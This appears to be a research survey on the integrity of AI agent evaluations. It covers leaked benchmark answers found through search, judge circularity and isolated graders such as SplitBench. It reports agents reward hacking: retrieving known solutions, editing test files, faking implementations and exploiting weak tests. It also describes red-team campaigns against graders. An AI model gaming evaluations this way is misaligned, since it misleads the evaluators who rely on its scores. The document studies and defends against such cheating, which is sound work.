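The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer at turn $t$ if it hasn't done so yet, and $h_0(t)$ is that chance when nothing has leaked. Each $x$ stands for one kind of leak (metadata, the question's context or an explicit answer) and switches from 0 to 1 once the agent has seen it. After the agent sees an explicit answer, the hazard is $e^{\beta_3}$ times as high, a factor that ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149. For metadata leakage, the factor was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. These factors measure how much sooner the agent reaches a correct answer. A leak doesn't inflate the final score if the agent would have reached the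 correct answer ten turns later anyway.

Wang and colleagues also ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of them, but search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because it already answered nearly every question correctly without search. Step Deep Research opened such pages for 9% of the questions and gained one point from search. Valyu Deep Research opened none on MedQA, probably because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed, it opened them for 65% or 78% of the 100 questions tested (the paper gives both figures).

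### What the agent would have done without the answer

Anthropic handled leaked BrowseComp answers in two different ways, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. After an improved detector found three more leaked answers in the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, where one model delegates the searching to others, the detector found 11. Anthropic updated its blocklist and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

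Each correction comes to 3 questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the second correction would have been 0.87 points, more than three times too large if the rerun is right. Eleven questions is a small sample. The corrections also cover only what the earlier detector had missed, so they don't measure how much an uncontrolled search would have raised the score.

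*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), a much larger audit by the coding company Cursor, found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs taken from public projects. Cursor built an agent to read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known repair, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's version history. Since the model solved 87.1% of the tasks, those runs account for about 55 points of its score. One might expect the model to lose most of those points without access to the known repairs.

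The model's score fell 14.1 points, to 73.0%, when Cursor removed the version history, blocked everything online except software packages, and reran the benchmark. If the other tasks were unaffected, the model must have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously retrieved, this time without retrieving them. The true inflation may be lower than 14.1 points, because the restriction also blocked documentation that a programmer could fairly read. Jain notes that the agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so the figure also depends on the prompt.

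In a third example, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty security puzzles in Cybench. They gave every agent a web search tool and, in the baseline, no rule against looking up solutions. The agents passed 210 of 506 attempts. A judge model, a pattern search and human reviewers together flagged 78 of those passes (37.1%) as involving cheating, and nearly all the cheating found in the baseline used web search. Counting only the unflagged passes lowers the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

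Kouremetis and colleagues attribute this 15-point gap entirely to cheating. This probably overstates the inflation, because it assumes that a model that cheated on a task would otherwise have failed it. Their next experiment suggests that many would have passed. When the prompt told agents not to search for the solution, the share of attempts passed cleanly rose to 36.0%. With a sterner prompt that threatened automatic failure, it was 34.4%. Comparing the baseline pass rate with these clean rates for the same models gives an inflation of about 6 or 7 points.

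The difference can be large for individual models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline, but only 8 of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as inflation by a factor of 2.4. With the milder prompt, it passed 20 tasks and the reviewers flagged none. The model could apparently pass about as many tasks without cheating, so its baseline score seems not to have overstated its ability, even though it cheated more often than any other model. The researchers ran each combination once and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks through chance, which could explain the gap between 19 and 20 but not the gap between 8 and 20.

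### Why the rates disagree

Hamin and Edelman report a rate of at least 0.3% for CAISI's Cybench logs, far below Dreadnode's 37.1%. Part of the difference arises because CAISI divides by all attempts and Dreadnode divides by successful ones.

| Source | Benchmark | What counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Success that used an online solution | All logs | At least 0.3% |
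| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Success that used newer code | All logs | At least 0.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench, medium tasks | Success with any sign of cheating | Successes | 37.1% |
| Han and colleagues | HLE | A Hugging Face copy among the sources | All questions | 3.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | MedMCQA | A page with the question and its answer | All questions | 24.3% |
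| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Success that retrieved the repair | Successes | 63% |

As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's rate is 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's. Differences in detection methods explain some of the gap. CAISI counted only successes in which the agent had used an online solution, and people confirmed each one. Dreadnode's reviewers flagged a run if the agent had searched for the puzzle's name or the contest it came from, whether or not the search turned up a solution, and they also counted attempts to read answers from the sandbox. An audit by Stein, Brown and others, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, found a rate between the two, with cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

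Contamination rates also depend on the detector within a single benchmark. On MedXpertQA, Wang and colleagues found a suspicious web address for 41% of the questions and an explicit answer for 0.9%. Their address patterns include the word "test", so a page about blood tests could count. A contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report describes the detector.

How agents access the internet also matters. CAISI's agents could reach it only through a command line or Python, whereas Dreadnode's had tools made for searching and reading web pages. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have found less cheating because their prompts already discouraged it. That may be true of some evaluations, but CAISI's Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs.

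The models had also changed. CAISI's logs contain only four successes with online solutions on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which were among the most capable models in the set. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had two cases in 498 tasks (0.4%) and the other four models had none, a difference that an average over all models hides. These counts are lower bounds because the detector can miss cases. CAISI saw failed attempts at cheating much more often than successful ones.

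The evidence that more capable models cheat more is mixed. Jain found this pattern among Claude models. When Cursor restricted access, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points. But GPT models didn't show the same increase, and Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between solving tasks and trying to cheat. A model needs some skill to find and use a leaked answer, but beyond that, its training and instructions may matter more than its general ability.

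A benchmark's age can't be the main reason its answers turn up in searches. Wang and colleagues give age as a reason for the high rates on older medical sets, which have had more time to spread across the web. But MedQA, from 2020, had leaks on 2.7% of its questions, while MedMCQA, from 2022, had leaks on 24.3%. The agent had more chances to find an answer on MedMCQA, where it took about 16 turns per question, compared with fewer than 7 on MedQA. The source of the questions and the coverage of the search tool seem to matter at least as much as age, as with Valyu and PubMed. Gemini Deep Research found answers to 60% of its MedQA sample, although Tongyi Deep Research rarely found them on the full set.

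### What leaks do to rankings

Leaks change a ranking only if they help some systems more than others. On HLE, the three Perplexity agents encountered Hugging Face copies at almost the same rate, so the leaks would have shifted their relative scores by a fraction of a point at most. Han and colleagues argue that a change of 1% can alter the ranking on a benchmark like HLE. That is possible when two systems are nearly tied, but they estimate the effect at about half that size, and their example of a narrow lead is the 2.2-point gap between o3 and o4-mini.

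Sampling error is often larger than the increase from answers found by search. With 1,266 questions and a score near 84%, the standard error is about 1 point, so Anthropic's corrections of 0.24 points are well within that error. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can alter model rankings, but they ran only one search agent on all six benchmarks, so their data can't show a change in rankings.

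Cursor's audit shows that restricting access can change how models rank. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of repairs in several programming languages. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, came ninth with 79.2% under normal access and last with 71.6% under restricted access. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth because its score hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed first despite losing 9 points. Cursor has some interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but a company is unlikely to exaggerate the fall of its own model.

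Throwing out every run with signs of cheating can also distort a ranking. In Dreadnode's baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for second place by tasks passed but came eighth by tasks passed cleanly. With the milder prompt against cheating, it came first by both measures. An evaluator who discarded its flagged baseline passes would have badly underrated it. Rerunning the flagged tasks with the leak blocked, as Anthropic did with its 11 multi-agent answers, takes more work but gives a much better estimate of what the model can do.

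## Whether graders favour systems that share their retrieval

Blocking leaked answers does not prevent the bias that arises when a judge accepts a system's mistakes because both found the same wrong page. A system that searches differently does not benefit from this bias, so it could rank lower than it deserves.

### An invented example with two systems

Suppose System A answers 80% of questions correctly and gets the other 20% wrong because it relies on retrieved pages that contain errors. A judge that reuses A's pages relies on the same errors, so it accepts every answer and reports a score of 100%.

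Another judge searches separately, but wrong pages mislead it on 20% of questions too. Assume that its errors are independent of A's, and that when both are wrong on a question, they reach the same wrong answer. This judge accepts A's answer when both are right or both are wrong, so it reports

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

System B uses another search engine and answers 85% of questions correctly. Its errors are independent of both judges' errors, so either judge gives it a score of $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.71$.

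| | True accuracy | Score when the judge reuses A's pages | Score when the judge searches separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| System B | 85% | 71% | 71% |

B is the better system, but the judge that reuses A's pages puts A 29 points ahead, so sharing can reverse a ranking. The separate judge gets the order right, but its independence adds error. It rejects many correct answers and accepts a few wrong ones, which shrinks the real gap from 5 points to 3. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, an evaluator would need about four times as many questions with this judge as with a perfect one to be equally sure that B is better.

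The same sum works for any degree of sharing. If the system is right with probability $a$ and the judge with probability $j$, then

$$\text{score} = aj + (1-a)(1-j) + 2c$$

Here $c$ is the covariance between the system being right and the judge being right, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same questions. It is 0 for independent errors and 0.16 when the judge reuses A's pages, which adds 32 points to the 68. A overtakes B once $c$ passes 0.015, a correlation of just over 0.09, so even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes would be enough when two systems are this close.

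Real questions usually have more than one possible wrong answer, so the separate judge and a system can both be wrong without agreeing. If the judge never made the same mistake as either system, A would score 64% and B would score 68%. Both scores would be even lower, but the order would be the same.

### Scoring search results with the tool that ordered them

The best experiments on circular evaluation come from research on search engines, where a judge grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, an open-source judge, on a track of TREC 2024 in which each system ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Its grades put the systems in much the same order as human assessors' grades did, and the researchers concluded that it could replace the assessors. Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance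 Assessment* (2024), and used the same data to simulate what would happen if every system adopted UMBRELA.

They re-ordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, leaving passages with equal grades in their original order. They then scored the new rankings with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top, using the human grades and then UMBRELA's. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades.

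Inflation alone wouldn't matter for a ranking if it raised every system equally. To compare the two orders, Clarke and Dietz used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, called discordant pairs. Identical rankings give a tau of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after the re-ordering. Discordant pairs rose from 8% to 18% of the 1,770 pairs, or from roughly 140 to 330.

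| Systems compared | Tau before re-ordering | Tau after re-ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Much of the disagreement about the best systems existed before the re-ordering. Among the top 5, tau after re-ordering was −0.40, but that is based on only 10 pairs of systems, 7 of them discordant, and people had judged just 27 of the queries. Part of the drop may also come from the systems becoming more alike. Once they all use the same grades, the remaining differences are small, and chance can reverse them more easily.

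The simulation also treated every system the same way, so it can't show how far UMBRELA favours systems that use a similar judge over systems that don't. A run that Clarke's team submitted to TREC is better evidence. The team pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from an earlier study, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessors. This is only one run, and the team built it to fool an automatic judge, but it suggests that a developer can benefit from merely approximating the grader.

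*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same simulation, so it isn't separate evidence, but it makes a useful comparison with BM25, the keyword search method. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten results, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would take that score seriously. This circularity is harder to notice when a language model does the grading, because most of its grades are sensible.

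### Whether the higher scores are earned

One reply is that a good judge is also a good ranker, so a system that uses one to rank its results deserves a higher score. Re-ordering with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' results by human grades, which supports this reply. In another submission, Clarke's team used a language model to re-order the track's baseline results, which rose from 9th to 4th place by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* therefore encourages developers to re-rank this way.

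But the improvement doesn't make the measurement reliable. Human assessors scored the top twelve systems about a quarter of a point lower than UMBRELA did, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A system that already orders its results as the judge would has corrected most of the errors that judge can detect. The remaining errors are largely ones the judge misses, so the evaluator needs another measurement to find them.

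Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested more directly whether judges favour rankers that use language models. For each of 43 queries from TREC 2019 and 54 from TREC 2020, they gave seven such rankers the same 100 passages found by BM25. They also used human grades to make "oracle" rankings of these passages, one in perfect order and the others with deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the best passage with the worst. Gemini models then judged all the rankings. The table shows NDCG for some of them, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

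| Ranking | People, 2019 | Gemini, 2019 | People, 2020 | Gemini, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| Ranker using FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Oracle with best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |

The four best oracle rankings scored higher than every language-model ranker in both years when scored with the human grades. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, all seven rankers scored higher than every oracle ranking. If the judge's errors were unrelated to the rankers' errors, the perfect oracle should still have scored higher than the rankers on average. The judge and the rankers therefore seem to assess relevance in a similar way that differs from the human grades.

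Balog and colleagues treat the human grades as the truth and call this a bias. They are probably mostly right, given how large the reversal is. But the human grades have only four levels and may sometimes be wrong, so the rankers could have detected some real differences that the oracle missed.

The comparison with BM25 gives less reason for concern. By the human grades, the Gemini ranker improved on BM25 by 0.241 in 2019 and 0.216 in 2020. By the judge's grades, it improved by 0.235 and 0.214. The judge scored both systems 0.20 to 0.24 higher than people did, but the gain was no larger by its grades, although higher starting scores also leave less room for improvement.

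Weak evidence also suggests that the judge favours its own model family. In 2020, people scored the FLAN-UL2 ranker slightly above the Gemini ranker, but the Gemini judge scored the Gemini ranker higher. The difference between the two rankers was statistically significant in both years under the judge's scores, but in neither year under people's scores.

The bias doesn't seem to come from a preference for machine-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten passages no higher than the originals. They tested only this combination of models.

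High scores alone are poor evidence of circularity, because judges also differ in how generously they grade. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of relevance grades that language models had produced for the same benchmark. Many of the sets gave similar system rankings but different absolute scores. An evaluator who suspects circularity should therefore look for changes in the ranking, or compare the scores with human grades.

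### Criteria that a system knows or can guess

A system can also match the grader's criteria. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Insider Knowledge*, using 19 requests for long reports with citations. For each request, human assessors had written 10 to 20 "nuggets" (key questions with accepted answers) without help from a language model. The grader, Auto-ARGUE, uses Llama 3.3 70B to check which nuggets a report covers and whether the cited documents support the report's sentences.

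The researchers built a system called Crucible that works in a similar way. It drafts a list of questions from the documents it retrieves, finds sentences that answer them and assembles these into a report. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it drafted a question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson. The assessors had the same question on their list, which Crucible had no access to.

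Dietz and Li's team then gave Crucible inside knowledge of the grading. Using the grader's prompts to discard sentences with poor citations raised its citation support score by 18–20%. Replacing its own list of nuggets with the assessors' raised the share of nuggets it covered by 44–59%. With both kinds of knowledge, it could score 0.97–0.99 on all four of the grader's measures.

These near-perfect scores are an upper limit, because the researchers gave Crucible the assessors' list to simulate perfect prediction. Predicting the list isn't necessarily a flaw, since a system that works out what a reader wants to know and answers those questions has done much of its job. But 10 to 20 nuggets cover only part of what makes a report good, and a system that aims at them can neglect the rest.

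The researchers compared two reports on the Roundup request, one by the basic system and one by the version with both kinds of inside knowledge. They couldn't agree which had more relevant facts, although one of them trusted the citations in the second report more. This isn't much evidence, because it covers only one topic and the judges built the system, but a large improvement should have been easier to see.

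Results from TREC 2025 also suggest that filtering citations with the grader's own check makes the check less informative. On one track, filtering raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all versions of the system scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On another track, where people checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the gap between those figures doesn't measure how much filtering inflated the automatic score. But people found differences between versions where the automatic grader found almost none.

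*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* calls criteria that a language model can guess "predictable secrets". Search could make them easier to guess. If the tram judge wrote its rubric from the top search results, the rubric might include a criterion about the contractor's bankruptcy. An agent that had read the same results would probably meet this criterion, while an agent that had relied on the audit might not. This could happen without any answer leaking, even if the rubric stayed secret.

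### Graders that search for evidence

Ranking experiments test how a judge orders passages, but the tram judge has to find evidence and decide whether a claim is true. SAFE, an early grader of this type, breaks a long answer into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. *EAVer* (2026) describes SAFE and two similar graders, FActScore and VeriScore, as fixed pipelines that check every claim independently, which makes them expensive and leads them to repeat searches.

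A grader's errors can still be correlated when it checks each claim separately. Suppose the tram report claims that the contractor went bankrupt, that work then stopped for a year, and that the stoppage caused the overrun. A grader like SAFE would search three times and might find the same news story each time, so one bad page would count as support for all three claims. EAVer groups related claims and stores the evidence for reuse, which saves searches but makes the verdicts depend more directly on the same pages.

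Some graders combine their own search with the system's sources. The judge in *DailyReport* writes queries for each claim and sends them to a commercial search service, but it also treats the pages that the report cites as key sources. Its score is the share of claims it found correct. If a report cited the bankruptcy story, the judge would therefore see that story even if its own search had missed it.

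*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every model in its search test the same search engine, Brave, and has a judge compare each answer with a reference answer. The judge does no searching, so it can't favour a model for having found the same pages. This method works only where a reference answer exists, as it does for the tram line's cost.

The grader's source of evidence can greatly affect scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that passages from stored articles supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search supported. Changing the source affected the scores more than changing the method meant to make the model more factual. A grader of this type gives a true claim the same label as a false one if it finds no support for it. It therefore seems reasonable to predict that a system that draws on the grader's source would have more of its claims accepted,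 even if they are no more often true. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't match the grader's source to the systems' sources.

Such graders are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to search. When the same researchers scored each response twice, the grader extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the responses.

### Retrieval errors and judgement errors

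Sharing a search engine matters most if judges err because they fail to find the right page. If they mostly misread the pages they find, a separate search engine won't help much. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for an automatic fact-checker running on Qwen 3.5, a small model with 9 billion parameters. It classified each of 293 claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. About two thirds of the claims came from benchmarks based on Wikipedia, and the rest were real-world claims that people had checked on the web.

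The researchers first gave the fact-checker small collections containing little besides the evidence human annotators had used. They then repeated the test with all of Wikipedia or, for the real-world claims, large archives of web pages. The table shows the errors on claims for which annotators had recorded evidence.

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the recorded evidence | 0 | 37 |
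| The search missed evidence that was there | 0 | 28 |
| The search found the evidence, but the judge didn't receive all of it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had the recorded evidence and still got it wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors came after the search had succeeded. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search had given the judge a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A later check flagged the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

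With the full collections, the recorded evidence was incomplete in 68 of the 90 errors. A shared index could matter in these cases, because a system using it might miss the same pages. But the missing pages didn't necessarily cause the errors, since other pages may have been good enough. For the web claims, the researchers could check only whether the fact-checker had reached the cited page, not whether it had found the right passage.

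The same test gives some idea of how much error a searching judge might add. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one Wikipedia benchmark, from 74% to 57% on the other, and from 65% to 36% on the web claims. A larger model might do better, but the 80% accuracy assumed for the hypothetical judge may be too high for hard questions. More searching didn't clearly help. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches used about nine times as many model calls as a single search and scored 1.5 points lower (95% interval −5.2 to +2.1).

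Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independent errors. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical evidence on 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. About 22% of the final verdicts were "not enough information". At least seven of the ten models ended with that verdict on 26 claims, whereas fewer than one such claim would be expected if the models had erred independently at those rates. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence was sufficient, so it may have been too thin for some of these claims. But the result is consistent with the concern that judges that see the same pages tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

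Different search methods can also lead to the same pages if they share a ranking model. In the small collections, one model re-ranked the results of a search by meaning and of a combined search by meaning and keywords. The judge then received the same evidence in the same order from both searches for 285 of the 293 claims. The two Wikipedia collections held only about 50 passages each, so the overlap would probably be smaller on the open web.

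### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only whether a system and its grader share a search engine. Clarke and Dietz had the systems and the grader share relevance grades. Balog and colleagues gave every ranker the same BM25 results, so retrieval never varied. Pavlíček and colleagues studied fact-checkers that had no other system to grade. Shared search plausibly biases a grader, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, and the effect can't be estimated from the ranking results. The 29-point lead in the invented example is large because that judge reuses all of A's pages.

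The experiment wouldn't need to be complicated. Researchers could run the same agent with two search engines, run the same judge with each of them, and have people establish the correct answers. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of the agent on engine $i$ from the judge on engine $j$, the effect of sharing is roughly

$$(s_{11} - s_{12}) - (s_{21} - s_{22})$$

A positive result would mean that agents do better with the judge that shares their engine. The subtraction removes most of the difference caused by one engine being better than the other. In the invented example, if one engine made both the agent and the judge 5 points more accurate, only about half a point of that advantage would remain in the result.

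The researchers would also have to repeat each run. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same fact-checker twice on the full collections, with almost identical requests, 32 of its 293 verdicts changed and its accuracy on one benchmark moved by more than 5 points. With only a single comparison, researchers could easily mistake a change of that size for an effect of shared search.

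## What separation costs and what it fails to stop

There is more evidence on where a grader should work than on shared search, because SplitBench and Gandalf both report tests of their graders. SplitBench keeps the expected answers outside every environment that the agent's code can reach. Gandalf puts a judge inside the agent's environment with read-only access. The tests show fairly clearly what is lost by separating the grader on coding tasks, but they provide much less evidence about what would be lost on office tasks.

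### Moving existing tasks to a separate grader

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE while keeping the original tests, and succeeded with 180.

| Why a task did not convert | Tasks |
|---|---|
| It needs special privileges or system paths | 5 |
| It sets a speed target | 4 |
| Its result is a running process | 3 |
| Its result lies outside any directory SplitBench could capture | 2 |
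| Its files exceed the size limit | 4 |
| The benchmark's own solution fails the benchmark's tests | 2 |
| It needs a bigger machine | 1 |
| A safety classifier stopped the model that was converting it | 1 |

Fourteen tasks, about 7% of the total, failed because of the design, through problems with privileges, speed targets, running processes or results that SplitBench can't capture. The other eight failed for reasons that have little to do with separation.

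The share of tasks lost depends heavily on the benchmark. Terminal-Bench lost 21 of its 89 tasks and DeepSWE lost one of 113, probably because DeepSWE's agents edit code in a repository, which is easy to copy. A benchmark of office work might lose more than Terminal-Bench did. Houlamy and colleagues note that when agents operate a computer or browser, the result is often the state of a live system, which copied files alone can't show.

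Conversion is cheap, with a median cost of about \$10 a task and a total of about \$3,000, although these figures leave out the coordinating agents and some later rework. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. The second agent was worth paying for, since it found something to fix in 173 of the 180 conversions and a security problem in 67.

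The researchers checked that the converted tasks still gave the same verdicts by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt every task twice under each grader, then grading the same files with both. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran whatever the agent had left, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests. In five more, the original tests crashed and the grader counted a pass. The last disagreement depended on timing. None occurred because SplitBench had failed to capture good work.

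The 98.7% leaves out some of the cases where separation is most likely to cause problems. Houlamy and colleagues excluded five converted tasks because the original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't include, such as a server the agent left running. The figure also omits seven attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol because two conversions wrongly rejected files that contained symbolic links (pointers to other files). Counting those seven as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%.

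The agents also passed about as often with either grader. Across both runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 241 attempts with the original graders and 243 with SplitBench, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 284 and 274. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop could be due to chance or to SplitBench's tighter rules on network access and installed software.

For coding tasks, the main drawback of separation is that some tasks can't be moved. For the rest, there is little sign of lost accuracy, at least if the original graders can be trusted.

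### What the attackers got past

There are good reasons not to trust the original graders. During conversion, the agents prepared 429 attacks that tried to pass by tampering with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of these, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence of its security, because a conversion counted as finished only once every attack prepared for it had failed. No such condition applied to the original graders, which are the ones people actually use, and more than half of the attacks worked on them.

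In a separate, fairer test of SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each task without solving it. In one set of attempts, the model had only the task and a general description of SplitBench. In the other, it could also read the grading code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the attempts that finished, SplitBench rejected 84% when the model had only the general description and 75% when it could also read the grading code.

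| How the attempt passed | With the general description | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| An error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| A faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| All passes | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

The campaign behind the zeros in the top row provides a lot of evidence about the grading but almost none about the isolation underneath it. The attacker was instructed not to escape the container or attack the relay or the proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The researchers reviewed the code for those parts themselves.

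Most of the passes exploited weak tests. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. One attempt passed with a file listing every number below ten million. SplitBench moves such tests to a safer place but doesn't fix their weaknesses. When the researchers gave the same files to the original graders, those graders also passed 40 of the 47 attempts that had exploited weak tests.

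The weak tests are also unevenly spread. They let an attacker through on 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. I think this difference matters more for anyone choosing a benchmark than the overall 75%. A separate grader closes most of the ways to pass DeepSWE tasks without doing the work, but it leaves over 40% of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks open to cheating, and the tests themselves need repair. Houlamy and colleagues cite BenchShield, a study of how agents can influence their rewards, which found that isolation did not improve how well the tests capture the intended task.

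The three faked implementations are harder to repair. In one of them, the agent had to add a set of statistical functions to a software library, and its code passed the work to a different library that already had them. The values were correct, and the Oracle compares outputs with the expected values but doesn't check how the code produced them. A reviewer could spot the handoff by reading the transcript, which includes the code for it.

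The two conversion errors were ordinary mistakes. In one, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the expected answer, and the attacker read it. In the other, the conversion never graded the server the agent was supposed to set up. The reviewing agent had approved both conversions. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person read each conversion if nobody runs an attack campaign on it.

They also ran the same attacker against the original graders. Safeguards interfered with 264 of the 360 attempts, so the result is rough. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. This comparison favors SplitBench because the attacker was targeting the original graders. Still, separation seems to have removed roughly three quarters of the successful cheating, and the rest relied on weak tests or public answers.

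### How closely Gandalf matches the bankers

Gandalf's main test measures how often a judge agrees with experts. Two practising investment bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria in the sample from BankerToolBench. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. In the final verdicts, the work met 66.3% of the criteria.

A judge that marked everything as met would therefore be right two thirds of the time without finding a single fault. To avoid rewarding that, Dücker and colleagues score judges by F1 on the unmet criteria:

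$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unmet criteria that the judge flags, $FP$ the number of met criteria that it flags by mistake, and $FN$ the number of unmet criteria that it misses. False alarms lower precision $P$, and misses lower recall $R$. A judge that always answers "met" scores 0, and one that always answers "unmet" scores 0.504 on this sample. On an average pass, Gandalf flagged 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and raised 111 false alarms, for a score of 0.864.

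Archipelago, which judges from text extracted from the changed files, scored 0.852 with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.006 to 0.034, so neither is measurably more accurate. Gandalf cost \$9.81 per pass over the 24 tasks, and Archipelago cost \$46.73.

That saving seems to come from grading many criteria together rather than from working in the agent's environment. Gandalf grades about half of a rubric in one session and reuses the files it has opened, while Archipelago makes a separate call for each criterion. When Dücker and colleagues limited Gandalf to four criteria per session, its cost rose to \$71.85, more than Archipelago's. An evaluator in a separate environment could group criteria just as well.

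The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the human ones. All four graders ran on Gemini 3 Flash. OpenClaw, the smaller set, has 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks.

| Grader | Errors, banking | Cost, banking | Errors, OpenClaw | Cost, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | \$9.81 | 5.3% | \$7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | \$46.73 | 21.8% | \$1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | \$80.92 | 7.6% | \$1.43 |
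| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | \$53.25 | 19.8% | \$12.12 |

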